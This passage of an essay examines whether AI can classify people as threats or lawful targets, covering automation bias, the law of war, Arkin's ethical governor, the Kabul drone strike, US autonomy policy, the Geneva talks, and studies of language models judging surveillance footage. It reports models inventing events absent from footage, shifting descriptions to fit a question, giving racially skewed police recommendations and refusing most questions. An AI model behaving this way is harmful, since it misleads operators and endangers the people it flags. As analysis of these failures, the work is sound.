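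These percentages combine good and bad advice, so they do not measure how often the AI misled people. It was often sensible to change an answer, since participants got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. In a separate analysis of the changes, people who had done badly in practice and had little background in AI replaced a wrong answer with a right one in about half of the relevant cases. For those who had done badly but had the most background in AI, the figure was nearly 70%.

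When the researchers described the adviser as well tested and trained, participants changed their answers most often for a human analyst, but they were more willing to follow the algorithm when the adviser was still in training. Replacing Lavender's rating with a confident colleague's opinion might therefore produce just as many approvals without proper scrutiny.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about Lavender. Members of the public were identifying aircraft in a survey, and nobody would die if they got it wrong. They also had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a Lavender reviewer began with a name the machine had already marked. This would probably make the reviewer more inclined to agree, but the study did not test it.

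Trained military operators have made similar mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which three people died, partly because the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification failed and partly because defaulting to the automated settings was established practice. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) study Army and Navy air-defence incidents, among other cases, and recommend changes to training, design and procedures to reduce the bias.

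An army could test whether its reviewers were checking anything by mixing in highly rated files on people it knew to be harmless and counting how many the reviewers approved. It would have to withdraw those files before anyone acted on them. The test would take little effort, and an approval rate close to 100% would show that the reviews offered almost no protection.

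## The law of war as a rule for machines

Lavender reportedly rated people on how much they resembled members of an armed group. A commander who follows the law of war must decide whether he may attack a particular person at a particular moment, which is a narrower question. Governments have been writing that law, also called international humanitarian law, for more than 150 years, and armies teach it to teenage recruits. It is far more detailed than the TSA's list of points, so it is a good test of whether carefully written rules would let a machine sort people correctly.

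### Whom soldiers may attack

The basic rule is distinction. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, the parties to a war must always distinguish civilians from combatants and may attack only combatants and military objectives. The protocol defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or a few similar groups, so it lists no features that a programmer could use to recognise one. Uniforms help identify combatants, but in many recent wars one side has seldom worn them.

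The protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether he is one. This works like an instruction to abstain, but the treaty doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applied only where substantial doubt remained, and that it did not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The United States never ratified the protocol, and the Pentagon's legal manual recognised a clear presumption of this kind only in 2023. A machine must be given a numerical threshold. If it attacked anyone it judged at least 95% likely not to be a civilian, and its estimates were accurate, a person who only just met that threshold would have a one-in-20 chance of being a civilian. Governments have never agreed whether that risk is acceptable.

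Combatants can gain protection too. Nobody may attack a soldier who has clearly shown that he wants to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to defend himself, as long as he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. Engineers could train a camera system to recognise raised hands, although at Willesden Green the same gesture counted as a sign of aggression. Wounds are harder to recognise, because a man lying still beside a rifle may be dying or taking aim.

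Civilians lose their protection "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". An attacker who has found a lawful target must still avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

### A man digging by a road at night

The protocol does not define direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, defined it in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009). An act must meet three conditions. First, it must reach a threshold of harm, which means it must be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to people or objects that the law protects from attack. Second, there must be direct causation,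 so the harm must result directly from the act or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part. Third, the act must have a belligerent nexus, which means it must be designed to cause that harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

Imagine that a drone's infrared camera shows a man crouching beside a road at two in the morning. He digs for ten minutes, lowers something into the hole, covers it and walks off towards a village. An army convoy will use the road at dawn.

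| Part of the test | What sensors could settle | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | That he buried an object, and perhaps, after a robot has inspected the hole, that it is a bomb | From the air, whether the object is a bomb or a water pipe |
| Direct causation | That he buried it himself | If he only dug the hole, whether he was part of a plan to put a bomb in it |
| Belligerent nexus | Very little | Whether the bomb is an attack on the army for its enemy or part of a feud over land |
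| Time | Where he is now | Whether he is still returning from the operation or has gone back to ordinary life |

The last row matters because, under the guidance, travelling to and from the place of an attack counts as part of the attack, but going to the market the next day does not.

Better sensors would help a great deal with the first row, because a bomb is a physical object that somebody can go and look for. Once the soldiers know that a bomb is buried under a road that only military convoys use, they can infer the belligerent nexus fairly easily too. But they would infer it from what they know about the road and the war, and the picture of the man would add little.

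The ICRC tied the nexus to the objective purpose of the act rather than to the person's state of mind, which makes it easier to establish. People who have no idea what they are taking part in are an exception. A driver who doesn't know there is a remote-controlled bomb hidden in his lorry keeps his protection, although on camera he would look the same as a driver who does know.

The requirement of direct causation produces results that seem odd when written into software. Planting a bomb counts as direct participation, but buying the parts or assembling them in a workshop generally does not. Soldiers could therefore attack a man planting a bomb at the roadside but not a civilian who built it that afternoon. But if the bomb-maker belongs to an organised armed group and his continuing job is to fight, they may attack him at any time until he leaves that role. A machine would then have to establish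 both his membership and his role, and Lavender's rating reportedly addressed only membership.

Not all lawyers accept the ICRC's definition. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, had argued some years earlier that grey areas should count as participation, because this gives civilians a reason to stay away from the fighting. He later criticised the guidance for giving too much weight to protecting civilians. If the drone's operators cannot tell whether the man has buried a bomb or a pipe, both readings protect him, because the doubt is about the facts. But if he has carried bomb parts to the roadside for someone else to assemble, the two readings could give different answers, and an engineer would have to choose between them before the machine was deployed.

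American soldiers near that road would also be following their standing rules of engagement, the orders that govern their use of force in self-defence. The unclassified 2005 text defines a hostile act as an attack or other use of force against US forces or others they protect, including force used to impede their mission. Hostile intent, despite its name, is defined as the threat of imminent use of such force, and "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate.

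These definitions drop the belligerent nexus, the part of the ICRC's test that sensors could do least to establish. If the man is burying a bomb under the convoy's route, he is threatening the soldiers, whether he acts for an enemy army or out of a private grudge. But the soldiers have to decide whether the threat is imminent, and the text sets no time limit. The threat may be imminent while he holds the detonator but not after he has gone home, and the convoy may be able to avoid it by taking another road.

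### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for giving such rules to machines in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He compared robots with real soldiers, who do not always follow the law. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About one in ten admitted to mistreating them.

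Arkin argued that a robot has no need to protect itself and no desire to avenge a dead friend, so it can hold its fire where a frightened or angry soldier would shoot. He also hoped it would avoid scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. The standard example is the USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

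Arkin designed a program called an ethical governor to sit between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon. It first compares the proposal with a list of constraints drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It blocks the attack if it would break any prohibition or if no order requires it, so a gap in the rules leads to inaction. The governor then estimates the damage that each available weapon would do to the surroundings and looks for the least damaging option. In a simulation based on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, it blocked an attack on Taliban fighters who had gathered in a cemetery.

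The governor can get the cemetery's location from a map, but it needs other software, or a person, to label the men there as Taliban fighters. If the label is wrong, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still approve an attack on mourners. Arkin acknowledged that telling combatants from civilians remained a hard research problem. He wanted such robots for narrow missions alongside soldiers, and later supported a moratorium until they could meet a high standard, but not a permanent ban.

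In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), the British roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that robots could not meet this standard because they lacked the sensory ability to tell civilians from combatants and the common sense to understand what people were doing. He added that the law has no definition of a civilian precise enough to program. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch gave the example of a frightened mother who runs towards her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a machine might register two armed people and a third charging.

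Part of this objection is weaker now than it was in 2012. A current vision-language model could quite possibly describe a mother running after two children with toy guns, which no robot could do then. One correct description would not show that the model could do this reliably from a drone, in dust, with one child hidden behind a wall. But this part of Sharkey's case depends on how good the technology is, so tests could overturn it.

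In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that the law of war presupposes human judgement, much as a criminal trial does. On his view, a person has to consider whether killing someone is justified, and an automatic process cannot do this even if it reaches the same answers. People who accept this argument will oppose autonomous weapons whatever error rate tests show. If the weapons do kill fewer civilians, the argument will be hard to accept for anyone concerned mainly with the number of civilian deaths.

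Arkin's case depends mostly on that "if", and the evidence he cites supports only part of it. A soldier who beats a prisoner knows that the man is a prisoner and breaks the rule anyway, which a machine that reliably followed its rules would not do. But a soldier who mistakes a farmer for a bomber may be trying hard to follow the rule. His error is one of classification, which better obedience would not prevent.

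### The Kabul strike

On 26 August 2021, a suicide bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in the city, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, Nutrition and Education International.

Analysts had followed the car for about eight hours. Intelligence had warned of an attack involving a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul, and they saw this one stop at a place they associated with Islamic State. Later they watched men load it with containers that they thought held explosives but that probably held water. The New York Times reconstructed Ahmadi's day from his office's security-camera footage and interviews with his colleagues. A week later, the US military admitted that it had killed an aid worker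 and his family by mistake.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes). The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, although he said this was easy to miss in real time.

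This case gives little support to Sharkey and Asaro. The analysts were human, had hours to think, and could have drawn on ordinary knowledge of commuting, offices and water shortages, but they still misjudged what they saw. A rule requiring a person to decide would not have changed the outcome, because people made the decision.

Arkin's case is not much stronger. The error looks like scenario fulfilment, which he hoped machines would avoid, and the people watching the screens were in no danger from the car. But a machine would have started from the same tip about a white Corolla and the same suspicion about the building. If it had learned to treat the loading of heavy containers into a suspect's car as a sign of a bomb, it would have raised its estimate with each stop, as the analysts did. The ethical governor would have received the label "attacker" for the suspect and searched for the least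 destructive way to kill him. The governor does offer a real but limited advantage, since it might have blocked the strike if another program had detected the child and the governor had rated the harm disproportionate.

The legal presumption did not protect Ahmadi either, because it applies only when the attacker is in doubt, and these analysts had largely stopped doubting. It would have failed in the same way with a machine that scored him at 97%. Said later recommended procedures to counter confirmation bias. An analyst assigned to argue that Ahmadi was on an ordinary working day could have asked what else might be in the containers. Software could also have listed other possibilities, but it could not have visited the office, where camera footage showed what the containers held.

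### Emblems that a machine can read

Another approach is to mark protected people and places so that a weapon has less to infer. Armies have used the red cross as the agreed sign of medical services since 1864. An annex to Additional Protocol I already adapts the idea for sensors. It recommends painting the red part of the emblem over a black undercoat so that infrared instruments can detect it, and it provides for radio and radar signals to identify medical aircraft.

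In 2022 the ICRC proposed a digital emblem to mark the computer systems of hospitals and relief organisations during cyber operations. Researchers at ETH Zurich designed a version in which a recognised authority signs the emblem cryptographically, so that anyone can check that it is genuine. They also wanted attackers to be able to look for the emblem without revealing themselves, since otherwise few would look. Ambulances could use the same principle, with a rooftop transmitter broadcasting a signed message. A drone would check the signature and not attack the vehicle if it was valid.

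A digitally signed signal identifying hospitals and ambulances would give a machine a rule it can follow, because checking a signature requires no judgement about anyone's intentions. The signature should be very hard to forge, unlike a painted cross, which is easy to copy, but a transmitter could still be stolen. An enemy who ignored the law could also use the signals to find hospitals, and a weapon that lost the signal because of jamming would treat an ambulance as an ordinary van.

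Recognising the red cross would not make a classifier better at judging people who do not display it. The law reserves the emblem mainly for medical services and the Red Cross and Red Crescent organisations, so a farmer or a food charity's driver would not normally be entitled to use it. The lack of an emblem does not indicate whether someone is a combatant. A programmer who treated it as evidence of hostility would put most civilians at greater risk, because they will never have one.

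### What "appropriate" human judgement means in Washington

The main American policy on weapons that choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in January 2023. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised weapon does the same while a person watches and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. However, Tan (2026) warns in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

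The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026) calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes similar wording from British policy ("appropriate human oversight") and NATO's principles ("appropriate levels of judgment and care"). An engineer could not tell from any of these phrases how long a person must look at a target or what the person must check.

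Officials do not describe the American requirement consistently. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, states that the directive does not require a human in the loop and that its drafters left those words out on purpose. But in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that the department maintains in the directive "that a human operator has always been in the loop". The official may be describing how the military uses its weapons today, but War on the Rocks is right about what the directive requires.

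According to the Congressional Research Service, the directive does not cover unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It would probably not apply to a database that rated people, as Lavender reportedly did, or to an unarmed drone that tested people for hostile intent, even if the resulting label led to a strike.

For the weapons it covers, the directive is stricter about targeting people than equipment. It exempts some supervised defensive weapons from review by senior officials, but only if they target materiel, such as incoming missiles. A practical reason for caution, according to War on the Rocks, is that it is easier to imagine proving that a weapon can recognise enemy ships or planes than proving that it can tell whether someone is a combatant.

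The policy is now under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how he would manage the risks if a quick revision compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

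Congress may write the existing wording into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That would make it harder for a future defence secretary to drop the phrase, but would not clarify what it means.

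Military doctrine is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The guidance envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", in place of systems in which a person starts each action. It also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

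If an analyst only monitored a weapon's attacks instead of approving them, an attack would go ahead unless he objected in time. His distraction or doubt would no longer prevent it, and the presumption of civilian status would depend on how quickly he reacted.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The ICRC wants a binding agreement that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. It would allow the rest, such as those that intercept missiles or attack tanks, under restrictions. Because no autonomous weapon could lawfully target people, nobody would have to program one to test whether a person is directly participating in hostilities.

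The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to review it, and the talks ran into the early hours of 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. The Guardian's account, summarised in LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), describes Russia as dragging out the talks. Ukraine, which is fighting Russia with large numbers of drones, was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

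The members settled for a two-year mandate. A group of government experts will draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a treaty was still possible, but the ICRC called it a missed opportunity. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

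States that oppose a new treaty argue that the existing law of war already applies to every weapon, so an unlawful attack is unlawful whether or not a machine selected the target. The United States has also argued at these talks that autonomy can make attacks more precise, and that a ban might outlaw weapons that would spare civilians. Competition is another reason to oppose a treaty. The White House's memorandum accuses rivals of using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and the revised targeting guidance suggests that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. A government that expects to need such systems will not want to give them up for a promise it cannot check, and checking would be difficult because the same drone might or might not wait for a person's approval, depending on its software.

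The argument from existing law is partly sound, but it depends on someone being able to apply that law through the machine. If a weapon cannot distinguish a man burying a bomb from a man burying a pipe, existing rules already forbid its use in many places where both might be digging. With a treaty, each army would not have to reach that conclusion alone and under pressure. The argument about precision is much stronger for weapons aimed at missiles, ships and tanks than for weapons aimed at people, so it is a stronger objection to a general ban than to the ICRC's narrower one.

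Verification is the hardest objection to answer. The ban on blinding lasers shows that states will sometimes give up a weapon before it is in wide use, but armies expect to lose more by giving up autonomy than they did by giving up those lasers. Supporters could avoid the need for consensus by negotiating outside the convention, as governments did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. However, the United States and Russia could stay out, as both did from the mine ban.

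## Language models given a written definition of a threat

The law of war requires a commander to apply a written definition to a particular person. Researchers can now give a language model such a definition as ordinary text, change the text, and measure how the answers change. Mokhtari and colleagues did some of this while building systems to review 799 clips from films, web videos and news footage. For each clip, a system had to answer Yes or No when asked whether a security operator needed to look at it.

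In most of their systems, one program detected objects, another tagged sounds and a third transcribed speech, while a vision-language model described every four seconds of video in up to 40 words. A language model then answered from these observations. The models that tagged speech and described video also had written instructions, and the first version of each set did not work properly.

### A new definition and a new wording

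Narrowing the speech tagger's definition of a threat cut the number of lines it marked from 715 to 129. The researchers say the first definition included orders, but the prompt in their appendix mentions only orders "at weapon point". The model had only the transcript, so it couldn't check whether the speaker held a weapon. It may have applied the part of the definition it could check, whether someone was giving an order.

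The narrower definition covered threats to hurt or kill someone and demands backed by threats of violence. It dropped verbal attacks from the first definition and stated that ordinary orders, arguments and insults were not threats. Any of these changes could account for most of the difference. The counts don't show how many of the 129 lines were real threats, or how many real threats the new definition lost.

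The video describer was told to mention weapons and other signs of danger only if it saw them, but it denied seeing any in 91% of its descriptions. These denials led other software, which compared the observations, to record 11,188 contradictions between them. The researchers then told the model to describe only what it saw and "not list things that are absent". Only 6% of the new descriptions contained a denial of any kind, and 16 contradictions remained.

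Unlike the video describer, which got a new wording, the speech tagger got a new definition. A new definition changes which cases belong to the category, so some answers that used to be right become wrong. *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection under Weak Supervision* (2025) formalises this by making the correct label depend on both the video and the definition, so a user who widens or narrows the definition can change the correct label for the same footage. For example, "Drop the bag!" is a threat if all orders count as threats, but not if only threats of violence do, so a model that changes its answer when the definition changes is following its instructions.

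Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning does not change the correct answers, so a change in the output is a sign of error. One can test whether the meaning has changed by looking for a scene where the two versions should produce different answers. There are almost no such scenes for the two video instructions, since both are requests to describe what is visible. The fall in denials from 91% to 6% was therefore almost entirely due to wording.

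Rewording the main instructions raised the language model's accuracy score by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily be chance. The researchers told the model that its job was to judge a clip, instead of telling it that it was the reasoning agent of a video review system, and rephrased the rest in the same way. But they tried only one paraphrase, and they didn't change the final question, which lists what counts as violence or danger. The result suggests that one can safely reword the text around a definition, but it doesn't show whether rewording the definition itself would affect the answers.

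Other studies found larger effects of wording. In *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), supposedly irrelevant changes to the system prompt and the answer scale significantly affected how models judged whether someone had broken a rule, though the rule's text and purpose still reliably influenced the judgements. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) reports that words such as "should" in a prompt strongly bias models towards finding an obligation. Anyone who writes a rule therefore has to test the exact sentences that the system will use.

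### Detectors that ignore the definition

A system can also score well without using its definition. Song and Lee (2026) call this definition blindness in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection*. They studied detectors that take a description of what to look for and score each video frame. If an operator changes the description from "shooting" to "explosion", the high scores should move from the gunfight to the blast, but one detector, LaGoVAD, gave nearly the same scores for both descriptions.

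Existing tests can hide this failure because most of the footage in them is uneventful. A common test takes one frame that fits the definition and one that doesn't, and checks which gets the higher score. In UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos, 96.4% of the frames that don't fit show nothing unusual, and only 3.6% show some other kind of incident. The overall result is therefore a weighted average:

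overall score = 0.964 × score against normal frames + 0.036 × score against other incidents.

LaGoVAD scored 80.8% at telling the requested incident from normal frames but 49.9% at telling it from other incidents, where guessing would give 50%. Its overall score was 79.7%, so a buyer who saw only that figure would not know about the second result. Song and Lee also tested a part of LaGoVAD that never receives the definition, and its overall score on two other collections was within 1.2 percentage points of the complete detector's.

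Their own method compares the score for the requested definition with the scores for competing ones, so signs of general trouble cancel out. This raised the score against other incidents to 64.6% on UCF-Crime and 88.1% on XD-Violence, the collection Mokhtari and colleagues used. On UCF-Crime, the method still got about one comparison in three wrong.

*ESOM* (2026) introduces a collection of surveillance videos in which annotators marked the same event as abnormal under some definitions but not others. A police force or shop could run a small version of this test by giving the software one recording and two definitions that should produce different alerts. Mokhtari and colleagues did not vary their list of incidents in this way, so their systems might have got much of their score by flagging anything dramatic.

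### What an F1 of 0.97 means

Their best systems reached an F1 of about 0.97. F1 combines precision, which is another name for positive predictive value, with recall, the share of real cases that the system finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect system scores 1, and a system that does badly on either measure scores low. A single audio-visual model, given the clip's frames and soundtrack directly, scored 0.968. The language model scored 0.967 when it read all the other programs' observations as plain text in chronological order. Replacing it with a larger one did not help.

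Of the 799 clips, 499 were violent, so a system that always answered Yes would have had an F1 of 0.77. If precision and recall were equal, a system with an F1 of 0.967 missed about 16 violent clips and flagged about 16 of the 300 normal ones, or 5.5%. If a control room received 10,000 clips, 10 of them violent, the same system with the same error rates would flag nearly all 10, along with about 550 harmless clips. Fewer than 2% of the flagged clips would be violent, and the F1 would be about 0.03.

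The clips were also probably easier than surveillance footage. Most were clear-cut, and a film director usually wants the audience to see who is attacking whom. The researchers took their correct answers from the collection's labels, which record violence rather than threats. For example, the collection labels the scene of threatening stares as normal, although it left both human annotators unsure.

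One annotator, who was also an author of the study, watched 36 clips labelled "normal" and did not consider four of them plainly harmless. The four included the stares, a tense confrontation, men trying to pull a girl down from a tree, and motorcyclists closing in on a car to attack the people inside. The other annotator saw no need for an operator to look at the motorcyclists. Elsewhere in the collection, a film scene in which a man points a gun at a guard is also labelled "normal". A system that warned an operator about any of these would have lost marks. The score of 0.97 is therefore weak evidence of how well a model recognises a threat before anyone carries it out.

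### Hiding the evidence behind an answer

The language model that read plain text also had to list the observations it based its answer on, such as a gunshot or a line of dialogue. The list might not show what the answer depended on, because a model can produce an answer and then cite whatever sounds relevant. To test this, Mokhtari and colleagues hid the cited observations, ran the model again and checked whether its answer changed. They then repeated the test, hiding an equal number of randomly chosen uncited observations instead.

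Hiding the cited evidence changed 49% of the decisions, while hiding random evidence changed 0.6%. The cited evidence therefore usually mattered to the decision. Where the decision stayed the same, the remaining evidence may have been enough, since a clip of a shooting can contain many gunshots. Random evidence is a rather weak comparison, though, because many observations in a clip have nothing to do with violence. A harder test would hide uncited observations that also mention weapons or screams.

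The deletion test shows whether an answer depends on the cited evidence, but not whether that evidence is true. In another version of the system, the language model searched the observations with tools instead of reading them all. This version raised 13 false alarms that the plain-text version avoided, eight of them caused by false object detections. A search for "gun" returned a supposed pistol without the surrounding descriptions that made a pistol implausible. If a false detection leads the model to answer Yes, deleting it will probably change the answer, and the citation will then pass the test.

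The searching version also missed 27 violent clips that the plain-text version caught. In 12 of them, it answered No even though it had seen every observation that the plain-text version cited.

The single audio-visual model's output contains no specific evidence that a tester could hide in this way. It does include the seconds in which the violence happens, but blacking those out would remove everything in them, so the tester couldn't tell whether the model had relied on a gun or a scream. The model was just as accurate as the plain-text system and used about a third of the computing time. An organisation that wants reasons it can test may therefore need about three times as much computing time.

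A separate check is needed of whether the reported events are in the footage. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, ran such a check on 27 public recordings from British police body cameras. They compared three models released in 2026 with their own system, using a fixed list of 16 types of event, such as handcuffing and Taser use. Another AI model judged whether the recording supported each reported event, and it agreed with human annotators on 96 of 100 events.

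Between 13.6% and 29.5% of the reported events were unsupported, depending on the system. The researchers included duplicates and events with only partial support in this count, as well as inventions. Still, the figures show that a model can use the terms it was given to report an observable act that isn't in the footage.

The systems also attributed between 27.7% and 47.6% of the spoken lines to the wrong kind of speaker, such as a member of the public instead of an officer, or failed to match them to any speaker. If an officer shouts "I'll shoot" and the software attributes the words to the man he is arresting, it will flag the wrong person as a threat, even with a good definition of a threat and a perfect transcript. All the systems were worst at detecting events in recordings full of shouting or crowd noise, though there were only three such recordings.

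### Describing a scene and judging it

People who ask software to list observable acts often plan to treat any listed act as a breach of a rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that this procedure gives harsher results than asking people directly whether someone has broken the rule. As a test of AI, the experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers trained small classifiers on labelled examples instead of giving a language model the rule. But most of the experiment concerned how people label things, and that part has not dated in the same way.

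The researchers wrote four rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in blocks of flats, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high skin exposure in the dress code. One group of participants looked at a picture or comment and said which of the features it had, without seeing the rule. If a participant ticked any feature, the researchers counted a breach. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group judged each one.

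The descriptive method produced more breaches under all four rules, though the two methods should have agreed because each rule depends only on its three features. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Participants also ticked 11 of the 12 features more often when they were only describing. Telling them the setting, such as an office or school, did not remove the gap.

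Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people deciding whether someone has broken a rule give the benefit of the doubt in close cases because a wrong finding may harm that person, whereas a wrong description is merely inaccurate.

Classifiers trained on descriptive labels wrongly reported breaches more often than those trained on normative labels, when the researchers compared both with the judgements of people who had read the rule. Training on descriptive labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels would.

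A company that trains a camera to recognise armed people could make the same mistake. It might pay workers to answer "Is he holding a long object?" and then program the camera to treat every long object as a weapon. Workers who read the rule and decided whether each man was armed would probably pick out fewer people. The experiment can't show how many fewer, because the researchers deliberately avoided features that depend on a person's intent.

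Direct judgement also has a drawback, because "Is he armed?" leaves more room for a worker's prejudice than "Is he holding a pole?" Balagopalan and colleagues reply that factual labels can also carry bias, and recommend collecting judgements under conditions designed to limit it. That is sensible but much more expensive.

### Whether to call the police

Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested three language models, all now long out of date, on 928 short clips that owners of Amazon Ring home cameras had shared online. Paid annotators found that 39.4% of the clips showed a theft or break-in. The researchers gave each model up to ten frames from each clip and asked either "Is there a crime happening?" or "Should the police be called?", repeating each question three times.

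| | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said a crime was happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Said to call the police | 20% | 46% | 44% |
| Said to call the police when annotators saw no crime | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

The GPT-4 figures leave out refusals, and GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about 80% of the time. None of Gemini's responses stated that a crime was happening, but 90% gave no clear answer to that question.

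In one clip, annotators saw only a visitor waiting at the door. When asked whether a crime was happening, GPT-4 described the person as reading some papers and said No. When asked whether to call the police, it described the person as going through what looked like someone else's mail and said Yes. The frames were the same, so the question had changed the description as well as the conclusion. Those two answers can be consistent in other cases, since someone who watches a stranger trying car doors might reasonably say that no crime is happening and still recommend calling the police.

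Jain and colleagues call the crime question factual, but answering it requires judging whether a rule has been broken. Their study therefore compares deciding whether an act fits a category with choosing an action. A purely descriptive question would have been something like "What is the visitor holding?" The word "should" in the police question may also have encouraged the models to say Yes, though the study did not test this.

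The models often differed on whether to call the police. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different kinds of answer for 30% of the videos they both answered, and GPT-4 and Claude did so for 77%. A company that switched suppliers without changing its instructions could therefore send the police to different people.

After controlling for the activity, the time of day and other factors, the researchers found that GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents. The researchers had not told the models where the clips came from. Darker skin did not make any model significantly more likely to answer Yes. Together, the measured factors explained between 10% and 37% of the variation in the answers, leaving most of it unexplained.

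Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment or the one on factual and normative labels with models from 2025 or 2026, but several newer studies cover related questions. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how urgently eleven models would send police in response to a call transcript. In the most racially loaded of its five scenarios, describing the suspect as a Black man lowered the urgency in seven of the eleven models in English. The same description raised the urgency in some models in another scenario, and made no measurable difference overall in the remaining three. The direction of a bias in one test therefore does not reliably predict its direction in another.

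Other researchers now ask one model different questions about the same case. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses the questions "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and "Do you report?" for identical situations. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) pairs a question about who is likely to be selected for something, such as a job, with one about who should be, because a model that reasons about what is right whatever the question would look fine on the second question alone. Someone testing a camera system could likewise ask what a man is doing and whether he has broken the rule, and look for clips where the second question changes the answer to the first.

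### Three instructions for one scene

Suppose that a silent camera above the door of a closed pharmacy shows a man banging on the glass with his fist at night. He has a metal torch in his other hand and is shouting at the pharmacist inside. He may want medicine for a sick child, or he may be trying to rob the place. The owner could give a vision-language model any of these instructions:

| Instruction | A possible answer | Error it invites |
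|---|---|---|
| "Tell me if anyone is a threat." | "Yes, an aggressive man with a weapon." | The model supplies its own definition |
| "Report anyone who hits a person, hits a door or window, or points a weapon." | "He hits the door and points a weapon." | The model reports an act that did not happen, or the owner treats a harmless act as a threat |
| The same list, with "For each act, answer yes, no or cannot tell, and give the time." | "Hits the door: yes, 4 to 9 seconds. Points a weapon: cannot tell." | The model abstains too often or too rarely |

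If the category is not defined, the owner has no standard for checking the answer. A different model, or the same model asked a slightly different question, might describe the man as a worried customer.

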